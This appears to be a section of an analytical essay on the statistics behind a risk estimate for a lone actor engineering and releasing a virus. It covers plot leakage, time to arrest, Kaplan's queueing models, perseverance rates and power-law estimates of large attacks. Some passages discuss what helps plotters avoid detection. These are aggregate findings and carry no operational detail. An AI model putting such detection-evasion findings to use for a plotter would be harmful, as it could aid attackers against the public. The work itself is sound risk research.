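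Better evidence that quiet plotters can fail comes from Ellis and Pantucci (2016). *Lone-Actor Terrorism* examined how the authorities found plotters, excluding those identified during or just after an incident. Among right-wing plotters, 40% came to light partly by chance. One injured himself testing a device, and police uncovered another man's plot after arresting him for urinating on a railway platform. Among religiously inspired plotters, 88% of interventions came from intelligence work. Some of that work may have started with a leak, but the published figures do not separate those cases.

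### Plotters missing from the samples

All of these researchers sampled people who became known as attackers or plotters. Ellis and colleagues warn that the public record often omits plots that the plotter abandoned or the authorities disrupted early. Either omission can distort the estimate.

Suppose there are 100 plotters, of whom 40 leak specifics. Police stop 30 of the 40, 20 of them so early that no charge or news story follows, and the other 10 attack. Of the 60 plotters who don't leak specifics, 45 attack. A researcher would find 80 cases, 20 of them leakers, and report that 25% leaked and 69% attacked. The true figures are 40% and 55%. The researcher would also conclude that half the leakers attacked, when a quarter did.

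If another 60 plotters leaked nothing and gave up unnoticed, the true share who leaked falls back to 25%, which happens to match the published figure, and the true share who attacked drops to 34%. A leakage figure can therefore be right even when the success rate inferred from the same sample is twice the true rate. As with START's database, an analyst who corrects for people who gave up also has to avoid counting them twice.

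How researchers choose and investigate cases can also affect their findings. Schuurman and colleagues chose most of their cases because the records were rich, and plotters who talk a lot leave richer records, so the sample may contain too many leakers. Attacks also prompt a search for warnings. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) reviewed the deadliest attack on Jews in American history and found 72% of the warning indicators on a standard threat-assessment checklist. Investigators seldom look as closely at people who behaved similarly but never attacked anyone.

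The Europeans who leaked may have been easier or harder to stop than the averages imply, depending on when they spoke. Ellis and colleagues tried to establish the timing, but the information was missing or unclear in too many cases. Schuurman and colleagues were more successful with their own cases and found that leakage generally began months or even years before the attack, though they regard their timings as only suggestive.

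### Threats that come to nothing

The chance that a leaker gets caught depends heavily on how many harmless people say similar things. Suppose a country has 20 million adults and 100 plotters, of whom 26 disclose specific plans. If one adult in 10,000 makes an equally specific threat without meaning it, there are 2,000 idle threats, and only about 1.3% of the people making threats are plotters. If the police can properly investigate 500 of these people and cannot tell which are serious, they will reach about a quarter of the 26 plotters.

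If only one adult in 100,000 makes such a threat, there are 200 idle threats, and the police can investigate everyone who makes one. Leakage among plotters is 26% in both cases, yet c₁ could be near 25% in one and near 100% in the other. The example also supports Righetti's focus on specific disclosures, because idle talk about a particular target on a particular day is presumably much rarer than extreme opinions and therefore easier to follow up.

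In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the general public about risk factors for violent extremism and compared the answers with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists. Some respondents answered direct questions. Others saw lists of statements and reported only how many applied to them, and some of this second group saw lists with an extra, sensitive statement. The difference in average count between those who saw the extra statement and those who didn't estimates the share of people it applies to, without anyone having to admit it. This method is meant to uncover more of the sensitive behaviour that people hide, but here it produced deflated figures, and the team judged direct questions more suitable.

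The lone actors had more exposure to extremism, while the general public reported more situational stress. No single factor predicted violent extremism. Clemmow and colleagues argue that researchers who don't compare terrorists with the general public are likely to overpredict violence, because traits that are common among terrorists may be just as common among everyone else.

The survey measured how far members of the public had witnessed leakage by others. That helps to show how often people come across threats, but it doesn't give the number of idle threats per real one. Even a good estimate of that number would leave c₁ unknown, because c₁ also depends on whether people who hear a threat report it. Ellis and Pantucci cite research that those closest to a potential extremist are often reluctant to intervene. In their data, 45% of leakage by religiously inspired plotters went to friends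 or family, while 41% of leakage by right-wing plotters was online.

Old cases may be a poor guide to current rates of disclosure. *Indicators of Lone Actor Violent Events*, by Gill, Horgan and colleagues, criticises studies in this field for pooling cases over long periods without checking whether an indicator appears mainly in one era. The leakage samples described here all end by 2019, so they include nobody who described a plan to a modern AI chatbot. A plan described to a chatbot reaches a company instead of a friend, and the chance of an arrest would depend on what the company monitors and reports.

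### Applying the figures to a virus

The people in these studies mostly used guns, knives and bombs. Ellis and colleagues found that every firearms plot they identified led to an attack, compared with 45% of explosives plots. They suggest that explosives are hard to acquire or make without detection, whereas a shooting takes less planning and gives the police fewer chances to intervene. In this respect, building a virus is more like making a bomb than planning a shooting, and it probably takes much longer. So c₁ and c₂ should both be higher for people building a virus than for gunmen.

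A group is also more likely to leak its plans than a single person. Schuurman and colleagues excluded pairs and trios, but Righetti's definition of a lone actor allows groups of up to five. If each member independently had a 26% chance of divulging specifics to an outsider, there would be a 78% chance that at least one member of a group of five would do so. Members of a group probably share habits of secrecy, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 26%.

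Skill may have the opposite effect. In the European data, the authorities prevented 18% of attacks planned by people with military training or experience and 36% of those planned by everyone else. Ellis and colleagues think such experience may have helped people avoid detection, though they could not establish the cause. People who have mastered difficult laboratory work may also be unusually careful. If so, a smaller share of them would reveal their plans than in the published samples, and the true ceiling for them would be higher than 74%.

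## Data on how long plotters stay free

Building a virus would take months, so a plotter's chance of finishing depends partly on how long they can work before the police arrest them. Righetti cites Smith and colleagues, who measured the time from a terrorist's first known preparatory act to arrest in American federal cases. Lone actors averaged more than 1,900 days, and by Righetti's reading of the study's chart, 80% lasted over a year. Group members averaged 370 days, and 50% lasted over a year.

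Righetti lists this in his summary as an upper bound of "<50%–80%" on operational success. The two figures are the one-year shares, so he in effect assumes that a plotter needs a year and that only arrest can stop them. He calls the range an upper bound because it is unclear how much illegal activity these people carried out while free.

### Who the long survivors were

The cases come from the American Terrorism Study, a database of federal prosecutions that followed FBI terrorism investigations. Smith and colleagues counted someone as a lone actor only if nobody helped to plan, prepare or commit the incident, which is stricter than Righetti's limit of five people. They measured the time from the first recorded activity relevant to planning or preparation until arrest or indictment, even if an attack happened in between.

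Lone actors committed 65 of the 264 incidents but made up only 6% of the terrorists. The brief counts 314 indicted people, while *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2015), a companion chapter on the same number of incidents, counts 268. If the 6% refers to indicted people, there were only 16 to 19 lone actors. If, for example, 15 of 19 lasted more than a year, the Wilson interval for that share would run from 57% to 91%.

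It also follows that the lone actors committed an average of more than three incidents each. A serial bomber who stays free for years after a first attack has a long survival time, even if that attack took only weeks to prepare. If Ted Kaczynski is in the sample, his 17 years of bombings add more than 300 days to the average for 19 people. Smith and colleagues found no difference between lone actors and group members in how long they planned, so most of the extra 1,500 days probably came after a first attack. Those days are irrelevant to estimating how long someone who has yet to release a virus would stay free.

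The brief also lists few preparatory acts for the lone actors: 162 for their 65 incidents, or about 2.5 per incident, compared with 8.4 for groups. Spread over 19 people and 1,900 days each, that is one recorded act per person every seven months. Someone building a virus would be active far more often, so the police would presumably have more to notice in a year of that work than in a year of these lone actors' activity.

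The research team later withdrew its comparison between lone actors and groups. *The Longevity of American Terrorists* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2018) reported that the relationship was "spurious", meaning that something other than acting alone accounted for it. The paper also examined ideology, changes in the Attorney General's guidelines for terrorism investigations, the amount of preparation and the sophistication of the attacks. Righetti's scenario concerns lone actors, but that alone is not a reason to apply the 80% figure to it.

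### From survival to a chance of finishing

To apply these figures to projects of other lengths, we need a *hazard*, the rate at which people who are still free get arrested. If the hazard is a constant *h* per year, the share still free after *t* years is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

If 80% of plotters stay free for a year, *h* is 0.22, and if 50% do, *h* is 0.69. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the share who stay free for three months is the fourth root of the share who stay free for a year.

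| Length of project | Still free if 80% last a year | Still free if 50% last a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95% | 84% |
| 6 months | 89% | 71% |
| 12 months | 80% | 50% |
| 24 months | 64% | 25% |

Righetti's range is therefore too low a ceiling for a three-month project and too high a ceiling for a two-year one. A year is a reasonable choice for science graduates. Using the median answers from his survey, Righetti calculates that 63% of graduates' laboratory successes would come from people who spend at least 12 months, and 85% from people who spend at least six. People with doctorates in laboratory biology could presumably work faster, so they would risk arrest for less time.

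The reported averages give a rough check on the assumption that the hazard is constant. The brief does not specify whether these averages are means or medians. They are probably means, because the brief uses the word "median" for the distances between terrorists' homes and the places where they prepared, but only "on average" for survival times.

| | Reported share lasting a year | Constant hazard, if the average is a mean | Constant hazard, if it is a median |
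|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors (1,900 days) | 80% | 83% | 88% |
| Group members (370 days) | 50% | 37% | 50% |

If the averages are means, a constant hazard fits the lone actors but not the groups. More group members lasted a year than a constant hazard with such a short mean would produce, so their hazard must have been low at first and higher later. That would put their survival at three months above 84%. If the averages are medians, a constant hazard fits the group figures almost exactly, and a sample of 19 lone actors is too small to distinguish 88% from 80%.

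### Who is missing and when the clock starts

The sample includes only people who eventually faced charges, so it omits plotters who were never caught, gave up unnoticed, or died in their attacks. Leaving out people who are still free makes the average time free look too short. Suppose plotters stay free for five years on average, at a constant hazard, and a researcher looks at everyone who started ten years ago. About 14% would still be free and missing from the records, and the average among the rest would be 3.4 years.

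Other errors make survival look too long. Investigators set a plot's starting date after they know about the attack, when an old purchase or trip can look like preparation. Any idle years that followed then count as plotting.

In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, used two dates to bound when each plot began. The plot had not begun before the early date, and it had certainly begun by the late date. For a plot against a shopping mall in Columbus, Ohio, these were 1 January 2000 and 6 August 2002. The arrest came in November 2003, so the plot had lasted from 16 months to nearly four years.

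The date of arrest can also be misleading, because the police may have known about a plot long before they ended it. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, a cooperating witness was already travelling with one of the plotters in August 2006, nine months before the arrests. Those nine months count towards survival time, but the plotters were free only because investigators were still collecting evidence.

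Some of these errors make the figures too high and others make them too low, and nobody has measured their sizes. The serial attackers, the idle years and the delayed arrests all make 80% look too high for someone working steadily on a virus. The 50% figure is harder to judge, because group members had fewer incidents each and the error from missing plotters could outweigh the others.

### Kaplan's estimate of plot duration

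Kaplan looked for jihadist plots to attack Americans in the United States between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. He found 26 in a New York University database of 1,054 federal terrorism prosecutions, most of which did not involve a specific plot, and nine more in a second list. Of the 35 plots, 28 ended in arrest and seven in an attack or attempted attack. In his lecture slides *Terror Queues*, Kaplan (2026) mentions leaving out "campfire plots" and other cases that a New York police expert helped him identify as not really plots.

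He found early and late starting dates for 30 of the plots. If a plot lasted at least *m* days and at most *n* days, and every starting date in between is equally likely, the probability of what he observed is

[S(m) − S(n)] ÷ (n − m)

where S(x) is the share of plots that last longer than *x* days. Kaplan also corrected for plots that ended outside his ten-year window, and then looked for the curve S that made the 30 observations most probable.

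A model with a constant hazard fitted poorly compared with a two-phase model (p = 0.006). The preferred model divides a plot into two phases of equal average length, the first for choosing a target and method and the second for logistics and execution. Each phase has a constant hazard of ending, but a plot has to get through both, so few plots end in the first weeks and the overall hazard rises with time. The average duration was 270 days (standard error 41), and 95% of plots lasted between 33 and 750 days. A method that assumed no particular shape for the curve gave an average of 268 days.

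From the average duration, Kaplan calculated how many plots were under way at a typical moment:

plots in progress = new plots per year × average duration in years

With 35 plots in 9.8 years, lasting 0.74 years on average, the long-run average is 2.64 active plots at a time. In his slides, he gives a 95% upper limit of 4.12 for that average and a conservative limit of seven for the actual number at any one time. He says such low numbers could mean either that the country spends too much on counterterrorism or that there are few plots because it spends so much.

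### Arrest, attack and giving up

Smith and colleagues measured time to arrest, whereas Kaplan's durations end at arrest or attack, whichever came first. A plotter may also give up. Statisticians call such alternatives *competing risks*, because whichever happens first prevents the others. If *a*, *d* and *g* are constant hazards of attack, arrest and giving up, then

share of plots that end in attack = a ÷ (a + d + g)

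average duration = 1 ÷ (a + d + g)

We cannot calculate the share of plots that succeed from their durations alone, because an average duration of one year is compatible with 80% of plots ending in attack or with 80% ending in arrest.

In a journal article also called *Terror Queues*, Kaplan (2010) modeled plots that end in arrest or attack, whichever comes first. He adapted the mathematics of waiting lines, treating plots as customers and undercover agents as the staff who have to find them. In his worked example, plotters start 100 plots a year, and each would take a year on average if nobody interfered. Thirty agents look for these plots. An agent who finds one stays with it until the arrests, which takes three months on average, and cannot look for others during that time.

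The example reaches a steady state with 15 agents busy and 15 searching. Together the searchers give each undetected plot a detection hazard of 1.5 a year, compared with an attack hazard of 1. Agents therefore stop 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, of plots, and the other 40% end in attacks. At any moment 40 plots are undetected, compared with 100 if there were no agents.

If each plot needed two years instead of one, with everything else unchanged, Kaplan's equations show the average time a plot stays undetected rising from about five months to seven, but the share that end in attack falling from 40% to 29%. Fewer of the slower plots succeed because agents have more time to find them. A long survival time can therefore accompany a low success rate, which is a serious problem for using Smith and colleagues' figures as evidence that detection is a weak barrier.

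Kaplan extended the model to cover false leads, which tie up agents in the same way as real plots. He applied it to suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007, when there were 19 successful attacks a year and the security service stopped another 66, or 78% of the total. Assuming that an attack takes three months to prepare, he calculated that about five plots were undetected at a time. He also assumed that only one in ten of the plots agents investigated was real, which meant that about 37 of the 41 busy teams were following false leads. The counts of successful and stopped attacks are data, but he guessed the number of teams and the share of false leads, and he presents the example only as an illustration.

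In these models, an undetected plot is as likely to be discovered on its first day as on its last. Kaplan (2015), in *The economics behind detecting terror plots*, proposed instead that the hazards of detection and attack rise together, because plotters do more as the attack approaches. If detection is always four times as likely as attack, agents stop 80% of plots however long the plots take, which matches the 28 arrests in 35 plots. Adding agents raises this share, but never to 100%. Doubling their number makes the ratio eight to one and raises the share only to 89%, a result that IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* (2014) reports from a talk by Kaplan.

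Kaplan thinks the American plots are consistent with this idea, but they are only a weak test of it. If the two hazards are proportional, plots that end in attack should last as long on average as plots that end in arrest. If we take the midpoint of each range of dates, the five dated plots that ended in attack lasted about 190 days on average, and the 25 that ended in arrest lasted about 295. Two very long plots account for much of the gap, and with only five attacks, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that quick plots are more likely to succeed.

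If the hazards of arrest and attack stay in proportion over time, arrest accounts for 80% of the total hazard at every moment. The share of plotters who would avoid arrest for a time *t*, if nothing else ended their plots, is then S(t)^0.8. This lets us compare Kaplan's data with the one-year figures that Righetti uses.

| Time needed | Plots still in progress (Kaplan's curve) | Would avoid arrest |
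|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 85% | 88% |
| 6 months | 61% | 67% |
| 12 months | 25% | 33% |

The one-year figure of 33% is well below Righetti's range of 50% to 80%. Kaplan's plotters were jihadists in the decade after 2001, when the FBI was concentrating on people like them, and many of the cases involved undercover agents or informants. A biologist with no known extremist ties might attract less attention. But Kaplan stops counting time at the attack and makes some allowance for doubtful starting dates, so his data come closer to measuring what Righetti needs.

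If the hazard of getting caught rises with time, a plotter who needs a year to make a virus is much more likely to be caught than one who needs three months. But the hazard may rise with visible preparations for an attack instead. Long laboratory work might then add little risk until the end, and the total chance of getting caught would depend less on the length of the project.

### How long people keep trying

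Kaplan's figures exclude abandoned plots. Suppose that for each of his 35 plots, ten others ended after a month because the plotters lost interest. Because these extra plots were so short, they would add only about three to the number in progress at a typical moment. But the share of all plots that ended in an attack would fall from 20% to under 2%.

Righetti accounts for giving up separately, using a perseverance rate that feeds into his estimate of laboratory success. The first row below gives that rate as a share of the people who put in at least one month of effort, with 90% intervals. The other rows give some of the evidence for it.

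| Source | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 32% [20–60%] | 16% [7–40%] | 8% [2–30%] | 4% [1–20%] |
| 13 CBRN plots | Over 46% | Over 38% | Over 23% | Over 8% |
| 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives | Over 67% | Over 33% | Over 7% | Over 7% |
| Survey of subject experts | 50% | 20% | 8% | Not asked |
| Survey of superforecasters | 50% | 25% | 8% | Not asked |
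| People in a dieting study | Under 71% | Under 44% | – | – |
| New Year's resolutions | Under 65% | Under 49% | Under 48% | – |

Rose Hadshar, who did much of this analysis for Righetti, read public accounts of the plots and judged how many months each had taken. Righetti treats her percentages as minimums because many of the plots ended in arrest and might otherwise have continued. The survey figures come from his appendix, and he doesn't explain why his main text gives about 35%, 15%, 5% and 1% for the same survey. He also used Gill and colleagues' data on lone actors, guessing how much effort went into activities such as firearms training. He includes the diets and resolutions only as a sanity check.

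The estimates follow a simple rule. If *t* is the number of months, the share who continue is

t^(−b)

with *b* equal to 1 [0.5 to 1.55]. At the central value, half the people drop out each time the duration doubles. The rate of giving up therefore falls with time, from about 50% a month after two months to about 8% a month after a year. In Kaplan's data, the rate at which plots end in arrest or attack rises over the same period, from about 7% a month to 16%. If both patterns hold, loss of interest ends most projects early on, and arrest becomes the larger threat to the few people who continue.

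At three months, Righetti's 32% is lower than the share in either set of case studies, even though he regards those shares as minimums. He has a reason to go lower, since people who quit after a few weeks rarely leave a public record, but he is guessing how much lower.

Treating an arrest as a loss of interest would also make the final estimate too low, because the arrests would be counted twice. Suppose 100 people start, and after three months the police have arrested 20, 40 have quit and 40 are still working. If the risks of arrest and quitting are independent and stay in the same ratio throughout, 54% would have persevered had there been no arrests, and 74% would have avoided arrest had nobody quit. Multiplying these gives the correct 40%. An analyst who mistakes the 40% for the share who would have persevered, and then multiplies it by the 74% who would have avoided arrest, gets 30%.

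Most of the laboratory successes expected from science graduates come from those who keep going for a year or more, so an error in the estimated share still going at twelve months matters more than an error at three months. Righetti's interval for the share of starters who keep going for at least a year is 2% to 30%, a fifteenfold range.

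## Statistics on how many attacks kill, and how many people

A plotter who avoids arrest and keeps working on the plot can still fail on the day of the attack. Righetti uses the Global Terrorism Database to judge how often this happens. In Europe, 25% of recorded attacks killed someone (about 5,500 of 21,500), compared with 11% in the United States (about 300 of 3,000). He argues that if most attackers were trying to kill, their operational planning must have been fairly poor.

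In his summary, he lists the result as ">10%–30%", a rough lower bound on operational success. He gives two reasons why people building a virus might do better. Police may notice someone buying explosives more readily than someone buying widely used biological equipment. Some attacks also fail for technical reasons, such as a faulty bomb, which his model already covers under laboratory success.

Both reasons are fair, but they only concern the difference between bombs and viruses. The percentages also have problems because of what START records and omits.

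### What START counts as an attack

The Global Terrorism Database holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an incident must be intentional, involve violence or an immediate threat of it, and be carried out by someone other than a state. It must also meet at least two of three further criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal, it is intended to coerce or send a message to a wider audience, and it falls outside legitimate warfare.

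Terrorism statistics include violence against property, so someone who burns down an empty office at night to make a political point appears as an attacker who killed nobody, although the attack went as planned.

START leaves out plots that nobody tried to carry out. The attackers must be "out the door" and on their way to attack, so planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies don't count. START does include attacks that fail after that point, such as when a planted bomb doesn't explode, police catch an arsonist before the fire starts, or an assassin misses.

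This rule matters a great deal for Righetti's purpose. People who have set out to attack have already got past most procurement and detection problems, so the share of them who kill mainly measures how often delivery works.

START and its predecessors have also changed how they find attacks. Pinkerton collected the records up to 1997, two other organisations covered 1998 to October 2011, and START has done so since. The records for 1993 went missing before START took over. START could find sources for only 15% of that year's estimated attacks, so it leaves the year out. It also warns that some media sources for 1998 to 2007 have since disappeared, which made a complete count harder.

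In 2012 START began using software to search more than a million news articles a day, and the number of recorded attacks rose sharply. START thinks the rise was partly real and partly a result of better searching. It warns users that changes in the number of attacks and casualties around January 1998, April 2008 and January 2012 may have the same explanation.

A more thorough search for past attacks probably lowers the share recorded as lethal, because newspapers rarely miss a deadly attack but often ignore a small fire. If a researcher knows of 25 lethal attacks and 75 nonlethal ones, and further searching finds another 50 nonlethal ones, the lethal share falls from 25% to 17% without any change in the terrorists' competence.

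### Correcting the lethal share

Suppose START records 100 attacks, of which 25 kill someone. If the attackers in 40 of the nonfatal attacks never meant to kill, only the other 60 attacks are relevant to how often attackers who mean to kill succeed, and the rate is 25 of 60, or 42%.

Suppose that for every recorded attack by someone who meant to kill, the police foiled one similar plot too early for START to include it. That adds 60 failures, and the rate falls to 25 of 120, or 21%, close to the uncorrected figure.

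In general, if *k* is the recorded lethal share, *p* the share of attackers who did not mean to kill, and *f* the number of unrecorded foiled plots for each recorded attack by someone who did, then

success rate = k ÷ [(1 − p) × (1 + f)]

This assumes that all the lethal attacks were deliberate killings. The two corrections cancel when *f* equals *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *p* is 40%, that means two foiled plots for every three such attacks.

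| Did not mean to kill (p) | Foiled plots per attack (f) | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25% | 11% |
| 40% | 0 | 42% | 18% |
| 40% | 1 | 21% | 9% |
| 40% | 4 | 8% | 4% |
| 70% | 0 | 83% | 37% |
| 70% | 1 | 42% | 18% |
| 70% | 4 | 17% | 7% |

Four foiled plots per attack is not an extreme assumption, since the American jihadist plots Kaplan studied ended in arrest four times as often as in an attack or attempted attack. Some of the people arrested may have already set out to attack when the police stopped them, which would make *f* smaller. The values of *p* are guesses.

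Righetti's ">10%–30%" is therefore a lower bound only if attacks not intended to harm people lower the estimate more than missing plots raise it, or if a virus-builder's advantages over a bomber make up the difference. When he estimates how many people try, he notes that the database may omit foiled and abandoned plots, which would make the risk look too low. In the estimate of operational success, the same omission makes the risk look too high.

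Killing at least one person is also a low threshold for success. A man who shoots one passer-by meets it, as does a group that blows up a crowded train. Neither attack is strong evidence of whether someone could carry out several months of covert laboratory work and then a release.

START has begun to collect data that would allow a better calculation for the United States. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2025) separates foiled plots, failed attacks and successful attacks. It also records whether the perpetrator intended a property crime, an attack with few casualties, or one that would kill or injure at least four people. With these data, an analyst could exclude the property crimes and include the foiled plots instead of guessing at *p* and *f*.

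An analyst would have to work from the numbers of deaths, because START counts an attack as successful if the perpetrator used the weapon, even if nobody was hurt. The dataset also covers school shootings, hate crimes and workplace violence, and it cannot include plots that nobody discovered.

### Extending the curve to larger attacks

Other researchers have used attack records to estimate the chance of a very large event without breaking it into steps. They measure how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises, then extend that trend to larger attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this method to the attacks of 11 September 2001, using a RAND database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They asked whether an attack as deadly as 9/11 had a probability below 1%, their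 threshold for a freak event.

Their main model is a *power law*. Above some minimum size *m*, the share of attacks that kill at least *x* people is

(x ÷ m)^(1 − α)

For these data *m* is 10 deaths and the exponent α is about 2.4, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 25 times rarer (10^1.4), however large the attack already is. The *tail* of a distribution is the part that covers the largest values. A power law has a heavy tail, while human height has a light one, because people over seven feet tall are rare and nobody is fourteen feet tall.

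The record contains 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, not counting 9/11. The formula gives the number of attacks we should expect at each higher death toll.

| Deaths | Attacks expected from the power law | Attacks in the record, without 9/11 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 102 | 102 |
| More than 100 | 39 | 33 |
| 500 or more | 4 | At most 1 |
| 2,749 or more | 0.38 | 0 |

The figure of 2,749 is the reported death toll in New York. An expected number of 0.38 such attacks in the 40 years gives a 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%, chance of at least one. The curve fits very well up to about 100 deaths. Above that there are fewer attacks than it predicts, though with numbers this small the shortfall could be chance. The largest attack left in the data, a coordinated truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500 people, so the estimate for 9/11 extends the curve well beyond the other data.

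To account for uncertainty about the curve, Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from the data and drew 13,274 attacks at random from the rest, allowing repeats, to produce a slightly different history. They fitted the curve to it, calculated the chance of an attack as large as 9/11, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. This technique is called the *bootstrap*. Their estimate is the average of the 10,000 answers, and the spread gives an interval.

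They also tried two curves that eventually fall faster than a power law, the stretched exponential and the lognormal. The data could not show which of the three was right.

| Curve | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, minimum size fixed at 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, minimum size estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
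| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

They summarise this as 11% to 35% and conclude that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier in size. That range covers only the central estimates, and their intervals together run from 6% to 67%.

The choice of data also matters. The Global Terrorism Database gave a probability of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Splitting the RAND attacks by type of weapon, fitting each type separately and combining the results gave 56%. Clauset and Woodard take these checks as support because none of them makes 9/11 look improbable. But the estimates differ by a factor of five even if one accepts the method, which matters to anyone who needs a probability.

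"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" forecast the chance of another attack at least as deadly as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. The chance was 4% to 12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% if there were 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000. No attack in those ten years killed as many people as 9/11, which was the more likely outcome under the first two scenarios. It counts against the 64% to 94% forecast only if there were in fact about 10,000 deadly attacks a year.

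### JASON's 23%

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, made an earlier estimate after the Defense Department asked whether anyone could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks. Using a power law that Clauset had published, JASON estimated a 23% chance of an attack the size of 9/11 between 1968 and 2006.

*What is the probability of a 9/11-size terrorist attack?* (Clauset, 2011) sets out the calculation. Using an exponent of 2.38, JASON put the chance that any one deadly attack would be as large as 9/11 at 0.0000282. Multiplying this by 9,101 attacks gives an expected number of 0.257, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.257), or 23%.

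Clauset and Woodard found that JASON had used a slightly wrong normalising constant, the number that makes the probabilities of all possible attack sizes add up to one. JASON's exponent and number of attacks would give about 15% with Clauset and Woodard's formula. Clauset and Woodard's newer data and an exponent of 2.4 raise this to 18%.

A larger problem is that JASON applied the power law to attacks of every size, starting at one death. If that were right, only 4% of deadly attacks would have killed at least ten people, but 7.5% did. Fitting the power law only to attacks with at least ten deaths raises the estimate to 32%. JASON's estimate of 23% is between the corrected figures because the wrong constant raised it and the poor fit lowered it.

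The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2009) reported that JASON also estimated about a 7% chance of another attack on that scale within ten years. This is close to what the historical 23% implies for a ten-year period at the same annual rate. Two years later, Clauset used a similar curve and got about 30% for the following decade, mainly because he assumed 1,000 deadly attacks a year, over four times the average in JASON's data.

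JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) concludes that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It recommends careful data collection and models of smaller, testable parts of the problem. Righetti partly follows this advice by dividing an attack into steps, although several of his steps are still untested.

### The statisticians' objections

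The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published six replies to Clauset and Woodard in 2013, all under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that the respondents questioned the data and the method for modelling rare events. Most praised the work, but several doubted its main conclusion.

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a special case. Their result depended almost entirely on which attacks they called large.

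| Attacks included | Number | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% | 3% to 18% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% | 0% to 7% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | About 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

They prefer a high threshold, which leaves fewer attacks to analyze but keeps small ones from distorting the estimate. They point out that in the southern United States, ordinary rain comes from thunderstorms but extreme rain comes mostly from tropical storms, so a record of thunderstorms is a poor guide to the worst floods. Similarly, they doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11.

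Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in the attacks with explosives. Clauset and Woodard had given this weapon type the highest chance of a 9/11-sized event, 37%. Their method of choosing the minimum size favours a curve that fits medium-sized attacks well, even if it misses the largest ones. When Mohler let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the estimate dropped to about 4%. Only 43 attacks lay beyond the bend, and the evidence for it was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

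He also calculated that, under the power law, the largest attack in a record of this length has a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than 37,000. Mohler asks whether knives or guns could ever kill that many people. If they couldn't, a single curve for all weapons must be at least partly wrong.

Schoenberg (2013) suggests using a power law that tapers off at the top, which sometimes fits earthquake data better than one without the taper. With such a curve, 9/11 might be an outlier after all. He also points out that it can be hard to say where one attack ends and another begins. START, for instance, would count four truck bombs in different parts of a city as four incidents, even if they exploded at almost the same time. Rules like this change the recorded sizes of the attacks that determine the tail.

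The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated artificial data with a known true probability and checked how often the 90% bootstrap intervals contained it. The intervals worked as intended in four of six set-ups, but in the other two they contained the true value only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of those two, the method tended to make the tail too heavy, which would make very large attacks look more likely than they are.

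Other replies concern the assumption that all attacks come from one unchanging process. White (2013) gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none in the next 40 years, because there had never been one, but three presidents had been killed by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

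Jeff Gill (2013), a political scientist, adds that the data mostly omit attacks that terrorists cancelled or governments thwarted. Schoenberg thinks few large attacks are missing. Both can be right, because a thwarted plot leaves no deaths to record. Gill also doubts that terrorists always want as many deaths as possible. The murder of one soldier in London in May 2013 drew far more attention in the West than attacks in Iraq that had killed 449 people a week earlier. Gill's doubt also weakens Righetti's assumption about the lethal share.

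In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism could produce it. They also warn that a flexible curve can easily fit noise when only a few dozen attacks are left. They accept that there is no clear statistical way to choose the minimum size or to compare models fitted to different numbers of attacks.

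The warning about noise is sound, because 33 attacks are too few to determine the shape of the tail, but for the same reason the data cannot rule out the lighter tails. The argument from mechanism is weaker, because Clauset and Woodard admit that researchers still disagree about which explanation, if any, is right. Judging from the attack data alone, the chance of a 9/11-sized attack in those 40 years could reasonably have been a third or well under a tenth.

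### From bombs to a virus that spreads

If the simple power law held up to 10,000 deaths, where Righetti's scenario begins, the expected number of attacks that large would be 0.063 in 40 years, or about 0.16% a year. Righetti's estimate for a lone actor causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year.

The agreement is a coincidence, because the curve covers every kind of terrorist using every kind of weapon, while Righetti's figure covers only lone actors using a virus. The 0.16% also depends on how common terrorism is. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the number in 2007, the same curve gives about 1% a year.

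The two models also differ greatly above 10,000 deaths. Under the power law, half of all attacks that reach 10,000 deaths kill fewer than about 16,400 people, and only about one in 630 kills a million or more. Righetti's distribution for deaths in an epidemic has a median of about a million.

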